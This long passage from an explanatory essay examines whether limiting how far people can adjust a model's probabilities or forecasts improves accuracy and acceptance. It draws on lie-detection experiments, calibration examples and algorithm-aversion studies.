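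Suppose a calibrated model flags cases with a probability above 0.05. Of 1,000 cases, 900 have a probability of 0.01, 75 have 0.08 and 25 have 0.40. These groups contain 9, 6 and 10 positives, respectively. The model flags the 100 cases in the upper two groups, catching 16 of the 25 positives and raising 84 false alarms. If people can adjust each probability by up to ten percentage points, they can change whether the case is flagged for 975 of the cases, all but the 25 at 0.40.

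A threshold of 0.05 implies that catching a positive does 19 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, so each catch earns 19 points and each false alarm loses one. On this scale, the model scores 220 and flagging nobody scores zero. A judge who guesses scores about −163 on average under the ten-point limit and −250 under full override, so the limit prevents less than a fifth of the loss from guessing.

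Even the bound on the Brier score offers little reassurance in this example. The model scores 0.0204. Someone who ignored the cases and always answered 0.025, the overall rate, would score 0.0244, so the model improves on that by only 0.004. A judge who adds ten percentage points to every probability worsens the model's score by the maximum of 0.01, to 0.0304, which is much worse than the score from ignoring the cases.

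A narrower limit would help, and so would a limit on the odds. If people could change the odds by a factor of at most 1.5, which matches ten points at a probability of 0.50, they could move only cases between about 0.034 and 0.073 across a threshold of 0.05. This example has no cases in that range.

### Overconfident and underconfident models

The rule that the best limit is a − 0.50 assumes that the model is calibrated, so that distance from the threshold indicates its chance of being right. In a miscalibrated model, that distance is not a reliable guide. The next table uses the 1,000 cases with a threshold of 0.50 and a limit of 0.10. The labels, order and 70% accuracy stay the same, and only the distances from the threshold change.

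| Model | Distance of the 400 near cases | Distance of the 600 far cases | Reachable cases | Accuracy with guessing judge | Accuracy with 65% judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Calibrated | 0.05 | 0.30 | 400 | 68% | 74% |
| Underconfident | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1,000 | 50% | 65% |

When the model is overconfident, the allowed adjustment is too small to change the label on any of its mistakes, so the 65% judge can't correct them. The judge can change every label if the model is underconfident, so adjusting within the limit works like full override, at least for the labels.

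Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, found a similar pattern without imposing a limit. They used a formula based on Bayes' rule to combine a person's label for an image with a model's probabilities, then varied the model's confidence without changing its labels. As confidence rose, the combination's error rate approached the model's own, and as confidence fell, it approached the person's. The combination made fewer errors with a calibrated model than at either extreme. In one test, the model alone mislabeled 6.10% of images, people alone mislabeled 4.62%, and the calibrated combination mislabeled 2.85%.

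The type of model gives some clue to whether its probabilities are too extreme or too cautious. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats every clue as independent, pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, while boosted trees push them away from the ends. Random forests can be expected to be underconfident, according to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, because some trees usually stray from the rest and pull the forest's probability away from 0 or 1. But Shaker and Hüllermeier found that a forest's calibration depends on its settings, and that a well-tuned forest does as well as or better than leading methods for correcting probabilities afterwards. Kleinberg and Verschuere's detector, a forest with standard settings, was right on 62% of the statements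 it scored within ten points of 0.50. A calibrated model would be right on at most 60% of them, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

Language models can be underconfident or overconfident in their answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability that each answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident overall, and nearly all its probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. If a company accepted answers rated 50% or higher and let reviewers adjust each probability by up to ten points, the reviewers could hardly ever change whether one of that model's answers was accepted.

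In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. In the main analysis of 87 problems, the stated chances averaged 0.617, and the model settled nine, or 10%. A threshold of 0.50 would label all 87 problems as solvable, and 78 of those labels would be wrong. A person who could adjust each probability by at most ten points could not correct 38 of the 78, because the model's stated chance for those was 0.60 or higher.

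A person who knew no geometry, but knew that the model was overconfident, could subtract ten percentage points from its probability for every problem. That would flip the 42 labels with a stated probability below 0.60, correcting 40 of them. Accuracy would rise from 10% to 54%, and the Brier score would improve from 0.351 to about 0.258. The AUC would stay at 0.714 because the order of the problems wouldn't change. Under full override, the same person could mark every problem as unsolvable and be right 90% of the time.

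Recalibration can produce that improvement from past outcomes, without human judgment about individual cases. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested two standard methods that learn to convert a model's probabilities into more accurate ones. Because the conversion also moves cases towards or away from the threshold, a designer should recalibrate the model before choosing the limit. The designer should also review the limit after any update that changes the model's confidence, even if its accuracy stays the same.

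## The lie-detection experiment that compared a limit with full override

The formulas show what a limit allows, but the outcome also depends on how people use that freedom. Kleinberg and Verschuere ran what seems to be the only published experiment that compares limited adjustment of a model's probabilities with both full override and the model alone.

### The statements and the detector

To collect statements, the researchers recruited 2,027 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant named their most significant activity outside work in the coming week, such as a brother's wedding. The researchers then asked those in the truthful group to describe the activity as specifically as possible and to say what they could to show that they were telling the truth. Those in the deceptive group looked at three activities from the truthful group and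 marked the ones that didn't apply to them. The researchers picked one of the marked activities at random, and the participant answered the same two questions while pretending that the plan was theirs.

Because the liars borrowed real plans, both groups wrote about the same kinds of activity. In the earlier experiment with hotel reviews, the honest reviewers had usually visited the hotel and the fake ones had not. A model can do well on such reviews by detecting whether the writer knows the hotel, rather than whether the writer is lying. That may be why the hotel model was right 94.9% of the time on its own, which left people little room to improve on it. With their input, accuracy was 95.1%.

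Kleinberg and Verschuere removed people whose answers were shorter than 15 words or too similar to each other, along with 29 who failed a check on their instructions. That left 1,640 statements. Half of the descriptions had 46 words or fewer, so the detector and the judges had little text to work with. The writers rated their motivation to be convincing at 8.45 out of 10 on average. The researchers couldn't check the plans, so the labels are correct only if the writers followed their instructions.

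The detector was right on 69% of the statements that the researchers had kept out of its training. A second version, which counted parts of speech instead of word categories, was right on 64%, so the judges worked with the first. An accuracy of 69% is fairly typical. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled 3,653 models from 25 years of research and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. The large language models in the pool, which include older systems such as GPT-4.5, did no better than simpler methods. The average may be too high, because studies that couldn't verify whether each statement was true tended to report higher accuracy than studies that could, by an estimated 5.7 percentage points.

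### The three groups of judges

In the second stage, 586 people judged 325 statements that the detector had not seen in training. Each judge read five statements and rated them on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). They saw only the description of the activity, not anything the writer had offered as proof. The researchers assigned the judges at random: 207 worked without the model, 177 could fully override its probability, and 202 could move it by up to ten points.

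Some judges started from the model's probability. Their instructions described it as the judgment of an AI programme that "was trained on some statements" but did not include the programme's accuracy, so the judges had to guess how much to trust it.

Each judge earned £1.25 plus £0.25 for every correct judgment. The bonus may have been a weak incentive for the group with the limit. If "correct" meant ending on the right side of the threshold, those judges couldn't affect their bonus on nearly half of the statements, because the limit kept them from moving the probability across the threshold.

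The table shows the results after averaging each group's ratings of a statement, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Source of the final probability | Accuracy | AUC | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.69 (0.63 to 0.74) | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.80) | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Limit of ten points | 0.67 (0.62 to 0.72) | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.79) | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Full override | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.58) | 0.49 (0.43 to 0.55) | 0.25 | 0.76 |
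| People alone | 0.50 (0.45 to 0.56) | 0.52 (0.46 to 0.58) | 0.24 | 0.78 |

Under full override, judges who started from the detector's probabilities did no better than judges who never saw them. With the limit, accuracy and AUC were slightly below the detector's own. A difference that small could easily be chance with 325 statements, so the limited judges may have helped a little or done somewhat more harm than the results suggest.

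*How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2021), the version published in *Acta Psychologica*, summarises the results as the preprint does. The model's accuracy was 69%. Accuracy was at chance when people could fully override the model, and there was no improvement when they could adjust its probability only within a limit.

Later papers sometimes fail to distinguish the two designs. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) says that performance fell to chance when people could "adjust or overrule" the machine's decision, but this is true only of the group that could overrule it. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) describes the judges' accuracy as no different from chance and doesn't mention the group that nearly matched the model.

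The limit barely changed the accuracy, but it changed the mix of errors. The published averages imply that about 169 of the 325 statements were deceptive. On that basis, the limited judges missed roughly 27 more liars than the model alone but wrongly flagged roughly 22 fewer honest people. An agency would prefer that result if it thought a false accusation did at least a quarter more harm than catching a liar did good.

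### How much damage the limit allowed

An adjustment of ten points could reverse the model's verdict on 180 of the 325 statements. The model had about 112 of these right and 68 wrong, so people could do much harm by reversing correct verdicts. Over all 325 statements, the model was right on about 224.

The limit alone didn't guarantee the near-tie. If the judges had flipped every correct label the limit let them flip, only 112 labels would have stayed correct, an accuracy of about 34%. If they had corrected every mistake they could within the limit and done nothing else, accuracy would have been about 90%. The near-tie also depended on the judges' restraint. They reversed only 51 of the model's labels, correcting 23 mistakes and introducing 28.

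The limit did protect the model's verdicts on the other 145 statements, where the model was relatively sure. The overall figures imply that the model was right on about 78% of these statements, while judges with full override were right on only about 46%. Full override led to roughly 58 fewer correct answers in total, and about 46 of those were on statements where a ten-point limit would have stopped judges from overturning the model.

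People should be most useful where the model is undecided. The next table gives accuracy for statements close to the threshold.

| Model's probability | Statements | Model alone | Limit of ten points | Full override | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 27 | 50% | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 101 | 56% | 53% | 49% | 47% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 180 | 62% | 59% | 55% | 53% |

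The 60% in the top row is only weakly encouraging, because it comes from at most 27 statements and its confidence interval runs from 39% to 79%. In the wider ranges, every group of people did worse than the model. If the limited judges had given all 180 reachable statements the labels chosen by people judging alone, accuracy would have been about 64%. They reached 67% because they mostly kept the model's labels.

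### Truth bias

People tend to believe what others tell them, which psychologists call truth bias. According to the psychologist Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, most people are honest most of the time, so believing them is sensible until something arouses suspicion. That habit works badly in an experiment like this one, where about 52% of the statements were lies. The true positive and true negative rates imply that people judging alone called only about 23% of the statements deceptive. The detector erred in the other direction, flagging about 59%.

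Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest that truth bias explains why people made the detector worse. Their evidence is the average distance that judges moved the slider towards "truthful":

| Group | Truthful statements | Deceptive statements |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (from 50) | 12.9 points | 11.2 points |
| Full override (from the model's probability) | 11.0 points | 20.8 points |
| Limit of ten points (from the model's probability) | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

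Under full override, judges moved lies almost twice as far towards "truthful" as they moved true statements. Kleinberg and Verschuere read this as a truth bias that was stronger for lies. A simpler explanation is that judges largely ignored the slider's starting point and settled in about the same place for lies and truths. The detector gave lies higher probabilities of deception on average, so the slider started further from the truthful end for lies, and judges would have had to move it further. The AUC of 0.49 fits this explanation, because it means the judges' final ratings separated lies from truths no better than chance.

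Truth bias can't be the whole problem, because a uniform shift towards "truthful" would have left the AUC at 0.75. Under full override the AUC dropped to 0.49, so the judges must also have changed the ranking of the statements because they didn't know which ones to trust.

With the limit, judges still leaned towards "truthful", but they disturbed the model's ranking of statements much less. They lowered the scores of lies and truths by nearly the same amount, and the AUC stayed at 0.74. The rates in the results table imply that almost all of the 51 reversed labels went from "deceptive" to "truthful". Raising the detector's threshold by a few points would have had much the same effect without any judges. The judges may not have caused all of the change, because the cut-off for human ratings was 52. A statement that the model put at 0.51 therefore became "truthful" even if nobody touched the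 slider.

The average shift was 16.1 points under full override and 1.6 under the limit, a larger difference than the limit alone would explain. If the shifts under full override roughly followed a bell curve, cutting each one off at ten points would have left an average between three and five. So the judges with the limit probably also behaved differently within the allowed range. They may have taken the green area as a sign that the detector was reliable, or found small adjustments not worth making.

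The shifts had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, which is too small to matter much for squared error. If they were unrelated to the model's errors, they would have added at most about 0.002 to the Brier score, well below the maximum of 0.01 under a ten-point limit. Kleinberg and Verschuere don't report Brier scores, so we don't know whether the shifts contained any useful information.

### Confident accusations

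The detector in that experiment was mediocre, and the judges didn't know how good it was. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would defer to a better detector if they knew its accuracy. Kleinberg and Verschuere were on the team. The final sample of 373 people each judged ten statements about a stay in hospital, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. The lies were embedded in otherwise plausible accounts, and each statement came with a possible motive for lying, such as getting more money from an insurer.

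Participants treated the AI's verdict as advice, with no limit on how far their own could differ from it. They saw the AI's verdict on one slider and gave theirs on another, which started in the middle. Both sliders ran from 50 points on the deceptive side to 50 on the truthful side, and a verdict further from the middle meant more confidence. One group worked with an AI that was right 89% of the time, and the other with one that was right 54% of the time.

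With the accurate AI, people achieved an AUC of 0.76, well below the AI's own 0.90. With the weak AI, they achieved 0.57, compared with the AI's 0.54, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a PsyPost news article about the study, Setionago (2026) reports the 0.76 as a detection rate of 76%, but an AUC of 0.76 doesn't mean that people labeled 76% of the statements correctly.

The next table shows the average difference between people's answers and the AI's verdict. Positive numbers mean people were more trusting than the AI, and negative numbers mean they were more suspicious.

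| AI's distance from the middle | Accurate AI, verdict "deceptive" | Accurate AI, verdict "truthful" | Weak AI, verdict "deceptive" | Weak AI, verdict "truthful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 10 to 19 | 11.6 | 4.6 | 15.9 | 0.1 |
| 20 to 29 | 14.9 | −3.7 | 21.0 | −10.2 |
| 30 to 39 | 25.2 | −8.5 | 27.2 | −12.1 |
| 40 to 50 | 26.4 | −15.1 | 39.5 | −22.6 |

People moved furthest from the most confident accusations. A ten-point limit would have reduced the average shift away from an accusation in every row except the top one. It would also have prevented people from changing the AI's label in about four out of five cases, since only a verdict within ten points of the middle could change sides. With the accurate AI, accuracy under this limit could only have been between about 71% and 91%. With the weak AI, it could only have been between about 43% and 63%, so the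 limit would also have preserved most of that AI's mistakes.

Even people who answered at random would deviate more from the AI's extreme scores than from its moderate ones. When a score is near one end of the scale, almost any other answer is far from it, towards the other end. Much of the pattern would therefore appear without the aversion to confident predictions, especially accusations, that Loconte and colleagues use to explain it.

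A simple rule reproduces most of the table's figures for the accurate AI: halve the score's distance from the middle, then add six points towards "truthful". An accusation 45 points from the middle ends up 16.5 points from it, a shift of 28.5. A "truthful" verdict of the same strength moves 16.5 points in the suspicious direction. The actual averages in the bottom row were 26.4 and 15.1. Someone following this rule would treat confident and hesitant verdicts the same way and be only mildly trusting. The extra six points are a kind of truth bias, but Loconte and colleagues report finding no general one, because people became more suspicious when the AI was confident that a statement was true.

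The researchers also simulated the AI and assigned its confidence at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. The weak AI's most confident accusations were correct only about 54% of the time, so people were right to pull them a long way towards the middle. With the accurate AI, people did throw away good information. But a real detector is usually more likely to be right when it is confident. Kleinberg and Verschuere's detector was right about 78% of the time on statements far from its threshold and 62% on those near it.

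Participants received £1.80 with no bonus for accuracy, so they had little reason to work out how to use the AI's verdicts. This can't be the only problem, because Kleinberg and Verschuere paid for correct answers and their override group still performed at chance. Overconfidence may also have contributed, since people who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to deviate from it more. On a scale from 1 (the AI is better) to 10 (I am better), even those with the 89% AI rated themselves 5.95 on average.

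### Better-informed judges

The judges in both experiments knew nothing about the case except what they read in a short text by a stranger. Kleinberg and Verschuere point out that their judges often couldn't tell whether a plan was unusual, because every writer described a different one. They also chose not to tell the judges about possible clues, such as a lack of detail, because research on lies about future plans had not produced clear findings.

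Loconte and colleagues cite research in which people did better than chance, reaching about 70% accuracy by using structured methods or simple rules, such as judging how detailed an account is. If the limited judges had been right on 70% of the reachable statements, they would have labeled 126 of the 180 correctly instead of the model's 112, and overall accuracy would have risen from 69% to about 73%. If the same judges had decided all the statements themselves, overall accuracy would have been only 70%. However, they might not be as accurate on the statements that confuse the detector.

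Real investigators may also have evidence from outside the statement, such as a passenger's hotel booking. Brennen and Magnussen argue that the most promising way for a person to catch a liar is to let a suspect give a free account and then reveal, late and gradually, what the police already know, so that contradictions between the two are exposed. A participant reading 46 words on a screen almost never has such private information, so we can learn little from the experiments about how a limit affects people who have good reasons to disagree with the model.

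When people see an algorithm's warning could matter as well. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed people clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants promise to share a prize and then secretly choose whether to split or steal it. According to UC San Diego Rady School of Management's *How AI can help stop the spread of misinformation* (2024), algorithms predicted the contestants' choices correctly 74% of the time, compared with 51% to 53% for people. People's accuracy improved significantly when they saw the algorithm's warning before the clip, but not when they saw it afterwards.

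Kleinberg and Verschuere placed the slider below the statement, so most judges had probably formed an opinion before they saw the model's figure. Showing the figure first might have made the judges with full override follow it more closely, which would have narrowed the gap between full override and the limit. Nobody seems to have tested this or repeated the experiment with a limit.

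## How people behave when their adjustments are limited

The judges in the lie-detection experiment had to work with the detector, but in many workplaces staff can ignore a model they distrust. A limit may therefore also affect whether people use the model at all. The main evidence comes from Dietvorst and colleagues, who limited changes to forecasts of students' test scores, not to probabilities. The later experiments in this section didn't limit changes to probabilities either.

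In an earlier paper, *Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts often preferred to rely on a human forecaster, even if they had seen the algorithm do better (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers called this reluctance to use algorithms algorithm aversion. Most participants who knew nothing about the algorithm's record were willing to use it, but an organisation can't rely on this willingness, because anyone who uses a forecasting model for long will see it make mistakes.

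### A little control goes a long way

In the first of three studies on reducing this aversion, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentiles of 20 real high school students on a maths test. A student's percentile is the percentage of students who scored lower. The participants saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's socioeconomic status and the student's favourite subject. A statistical model used the same nine facts, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5.

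Three of the four groups had to decide at the start whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts for 20 students or on their own. In the group that couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model. In the group that could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it. In the group that could overrule it completely, but only for 10 of the 20 students, 73% chose it. Anyone who rejected the model worked without seeing its forecasts. The fourth group saw the model's forecast for every student and could use it as they liked.

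The group that had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all made larger errors than every other group. More of its members relied on their own forecasts, though they were no worse at forecasting than people in the other groups.

The second study varied the size of the limit, using 816 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. When people couldn't change the model's output, 47% chose to use it. When they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. Reducing the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 had no detectable effect on people's willingness to use the model. But each group had only about 200 people, so a moderate effect is still possible. The true share choosing the model could be anywhere from about 12 points higher with the widest limit than with the narrowest to 6 points lower.

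Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but don't care much about the amount. Each participant saw only one limit, which may partly explain this finding. Someone allowed to move a forecast by 2 percentiles might feel differently after learning that a colleague is allowed to move it by 10. The researchers also point out that a limit of 1 or 20 percentiles might have changed how many people chose the model.

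### How much of the limit people use

People who chose the model in the second study changed its forecasts by an average of 5.00 percentiles under the limit of 10, 2.61 under the limit of 5, and 1.33 under the limit of 2, which is 50%, 52% and 67% of the allowed amount. The researchers found this surprising. Since people allowed to move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by five on average, one would expect people limited to two to use nearly the full amount most of the time.

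Suppose the changes under the limit of 10 ranged evenly from 0 to 10, which would give the average of 5. Cutting each change off at 5 would then leave an average of 3.75, and cutting it off at 2 would leave 1.80. The actual averages were about a quarter to a third lower. People seem to have scaled their changes down to fit the limit, perhaps because they took the limit as a guide to what counted as a big change.

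The averages alone don't prove this. If half the people's changes had been zero and the other half the full ten percentiles, cutting them off at five and two would have left averages of 2.50 and 1.00, which are not far from the actual figures. But in the first study, the changes of people who had no limit averaged 8.18 percentiles. If those changes roughly followed a bell curve, cutting them off at ten would leave an average of about 6.4. The actual average under the limit of ten was 4.71, though only among people who had chosen the model. The lie-detection judges also held back under their limit.

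Researchers who simulate a limit by capping judgments that people made without one will therefore probably overestimate how much people change the model's probability, and so overestimate both the damage people do and the mistakes they correct.

### When nobody could refuse the model

The third study had 818 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, and two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, nobody could opt out. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter to adjust them by up to ten percentiles, and a quarter to use them freely.

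The model alone had significantly smaller errors than the people who used it freely. The group whose adjustments were limited fell in between and did not differ detectably from either. So there is no sign that limited adjustment improved on the model, and any harm was too small to detect in this sample.

People who could adjust the model's forecasts within a limit were about as satisfied with the process as people with complete freedom, and both groups were more satisfied than people who had to accept the forecasts. All three groups were similarly confident that their process had performed well.

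Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round. They could use the model alone, their own forecasts alone, or a combination of the two, which was limited for some people and unrestricted for others. Of those who had worked under the limit, 53% chose to do so again, compared with 51% of those who had worked without one. In every group, more than 80% used the model in some form, so seeing its errors didn't make many people stop using it.

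Having some control in the first round may also have made people more willing to give it up. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to change the forecasts chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. But the people who hadn't been able to change the forecasts also made none of their own in the first round, so they saw the model's errors without learning how large their own would have been. That could explain part of the difference.

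The table shows the average errors in the second round.

| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with a limit of ten | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model used freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

The difference between the top two rows was not statistically significant, and people had chosen their own methods, so we can't conclude that limited adjustment beat the model. Those who picked the limit may have been more careful than those who picked complete freedom, and so might have done better under any method.

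Comparing people by the options they were given, rather than the one they chose, avoids this problem. Half of those who had used the model alone in the first round could choose the limited combination in the second, and the other half could choose the free one. The half with the limited option made smaller errors overall. This is better evidence that limiting people's adjustments works better than leaving them free, at least for people who have no information about the students beyond what the model uses.

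### The limit as the price of acceptance

Dietvorst and colleagues argue for letting people adjust a model's forecasts even if the adjustments don't improve accuracy, because many people won't use a model they can't change. A small amount of control persuades a good share of them to accept it. Their adjustments may make the forecasts a little worse, but the result is still much better than what they would have produced alone.

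Whether this works out depends on five numbers. Let h be the average error of people working alone, m the model's error, and b the error after people have adjusted the model within the limit. Let u₀ be the share of people who accept the model when they can't change it, and u₁ the share who accept it with the limit. If people who refuse the model are equally accurate in both situations, the limit reduces the average error of the whole group when

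b − m < (1 − u₀/u₁)(h − m)

The left side is the accuracy lost through adjustment. The right side is the most accuracy that can be lost before the organisation would be better off with a take-it-or-leave-it model. This maximum is higher if many more people use the model when they can adjust it within the limit, or if people do badly on their own.

In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) had 157 students at a German university forecast a share price that averaged about €100, with a forecasting computer available to help. 44% of students chose to use the computer's forecasts when they couldn't change them, and 69% chose to use them when they could adjust each one by up to €5. Forecasts were off by an average of €18.28 when students worked alone, €13.40 when the computer's forecasts were left unchanged, and €13.52 when students adjusted them.

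By the formula, adjustments could have increased the error by up to €1.76 per forecast, but they increased it by only €0.12. The average error across everyone, including those who refused the computer's forecasts, was €15.14 with the limit and €16.18 without it. As in Dietvorst and colleagues' second study, people used only part of the adjustment they were allowed, moving the forecasts by an average of €2.11 out of a possible €5.

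Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 280 people forecast how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. The average was 190 bikes. Participants knew the model was typically off by 80 bikes. When they couldn't change its forecasts, 51% chose the model, compared with 74% when they could move each forecast by up to 50 bikes. The average error fell from 128 bikes to 110.

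Those averages mix people who used the model with people who refused it. If the model's error was 80 bikes here too, and those who refused it were equally accurate in both groups, then people working alone were off by about 179 bikes, and people adjusting the model within the limit were off by about 85. On these figures, adjustment added about 5 bikes of error per forecast, and the organisation could have accepted about 30.

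Bohlen and colleagues also had a group who saw every forecast and could change it by any amount. Their average error was 100 bikes, slightly lower than the limited group's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The limited group was at a disadvantage because a quarter of its members had turned the model down and never saw its forecasts. An organisation that can show everyone the model's forecast may therefore get much of the benefit without a limit. It would still do worse than the model alone, which had an error of about 80 bikes.

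### Do people reject models they can't change?

The next table lists the experiments in which people chose between a model and their own forecasts. The third row is a follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues.

| Experiment | Limit | Accepted the fixed model | Accepted the adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first study | 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second study | 10, 5 or 2 percentiles | 47% | 71%, 71%, 68% |
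| Dietvorst and colleagues, follow-up | 5 percentiles | 46% | 69% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | €5 | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 50 bikes | 51% | 74% |

In these experiments, about half to two-thirds of people refused a model they couldn't change. Professionals can be reluctant too. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms when making predictions about patients.

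But people who refuse a model in favour of their own judgment don't necessarily dislike algorithms. The follow-up tested this by offering some of its 2,014 participants another person's forecasts instead of a model's. Only 21% accepted the other person's forecasts when they couldn't change them, and 41% did when they could adjust them by up to five percentiles. The increase was almost the same for the model. People were reluctant to commit to forecasts that weren't their own, and more reluctant when the forecasts came from a human than from a model.

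In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, the same task of predicting test scores. Participants chose between a model's recommendations and another person's, with no option to rely on their own judgment alone. They knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. Even when they had to accept the recommendations unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. That share rose by 7 percentage points when they could change the recommendations by any amount.

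Two more recent papers also cast doubt on the idea that people generally dislike algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to judge whether answers to economics questions were correct. Participants didn't systematically favour answers from human economists over those from AI chatbots. This experiment is less relevant to the workplace problem, because nobody had to hand over a decision. In three experiments on financial and romantic decisions, with 841 participants in total, Gabi Schaap found little evidence that people avoid algorithms by default. Participants weighed the control they would keep against what they stood to gain, and the balance depended on the kind of decision.

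These findings weaken the idea of algorithm aversion more than they weaken the case for a limit. The acceptance argument works as long as people would otherwise rely on their own inferior forecasts, whether because they distrust machines or because they think highly of themselves. But a bank has more to gain from persuading its analysts to use the model if they would otherwise make their own forecasts than if they would consult an equally good colleague.

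### Does a small limit win people over?

Apart from the first study, which had an unusually low starting point, the increases in the table are all between 21 and 25 percentage points. That is a narrow range for different tasks in different countries. Cheng and Chouldechova described a replication with online workers in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). But their later paper, *A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (2023), only partly confirmed that control over a model's output reduces aversion, and it reported problems reproducing the earlier findings.

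Researchers have also tried to make people more willing to use a model without letting them change individual forecasts. Gubaydullina and colleagues let one group choose how much weight the computer gave to one of its four inputs. In that group, 58% accepted the computer, but the increase from 44% was not statistically significant. Cheng and Chouldechova found that letting people choose the type of algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them change its inputs did not. Bohlen and colleagues showed some participants graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the bike forecasts. Of those who saw the graphs, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

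A bigger weakness is that the participants were students and online workers, who could lose at most a small bonus. Most of them made a single choice before they had used the model. A probation officer who may have to explain a decision in court has other reasons to want control, and may not be satisfied with a small amount of it. Dietvorst and colleagues say that tests with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

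### Is the lost accuracy worth it?

In the share-price and bike experiments, people's adjustments added much less error than their greater use of the model removed. That result depends on people being much less accurate than the model when they work alone. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the human recommendations were as accurate as the model's, so having more people choose the model did not reduce error. People's adjustments, which had no limit, raised the average error from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0.

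Participants in that experiment changed 63% of the recommendations. They changed 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the others. Their changes to the worse recommendations were also smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3. A limit of ten percentiles would have prevented some of the larger changes, but there is little sign that people were using their changes to correct the worst forecasts.

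According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a need to contribute leads people to adjust forecasts they would do better to leave alone. If that is right, allowing small adjustments could satisfy the need with little loss of accuracy. That would fit the third study's finding that people were as satisfied with a limit as with complete freedom.

### When use of the model is compulsory

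The acceptance argument does not apply when everyone has to use the model. Both u₀ and u₁ are then 1, so the right side of the formula is zero, and allowing limited adjustment improves accuracy only if the adjustments themselves improve the model's predictions. Everyone had to use the model in the first round of the third study and in the lie-detection experiment, and limited adjustment did not do detectably better than the model alone in either.

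An employer might still allow limited adjustments to protect morale. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that staff who must accept a model's forecasts unchanged may become dissatisfied or push for the rule to be dropped. Staff may also mostly ignore a model they are required to use. A caseworker may enter the model's risk score in the file, as the rules require, and then decide from their own impression of the family. The real value of u₀ is then well below 1, and allowing limited adjustments could help after all. An agency can find out whether this is happening by checking how often its decisions follow the score.

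If as many people accept the model with a limit of two percentiles as with a limit of ten, an organisation that cares only about acceptance should choose two, or even less. Gubaydullina and colleagues even suggest research on giving users only the illusion of control, which would reduce aversion without making the forecasts worse. But a person with only an illusion of control can't correct a mistake, so this would defeat the purpose of human oversight.

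The illusion may also be harder to maintain with a classifier. In the test-score task, even a change of two percentiles moves the forecast closer to or further from the student's actual result. But when a probability has to become a label, most small changes don't change the decision. A two-point limit would have let the lie-detection judges reverse the detector's verdict on fewer than one statement in ten. People who notice that their adjustments almost never change a verdict may stop valuing them, or stop reading the cases carefully. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a limit on probabilities makes people more willing to accept a classifier.

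## When a large adjustment is the right one

A limit of two percentiles may be enough to make people accept a model, but it would also stop them from correcting any serious mistake. The main argument against a tight limit is that it blocks the corrections most worth having:

1. People sometimes have private information.
2. They can tell which cases it bears on.
3. In those cases, they move the model's output in the right direction and far enough.
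4. A limit therefore blocks the most valuable corrections.

### The broken leg

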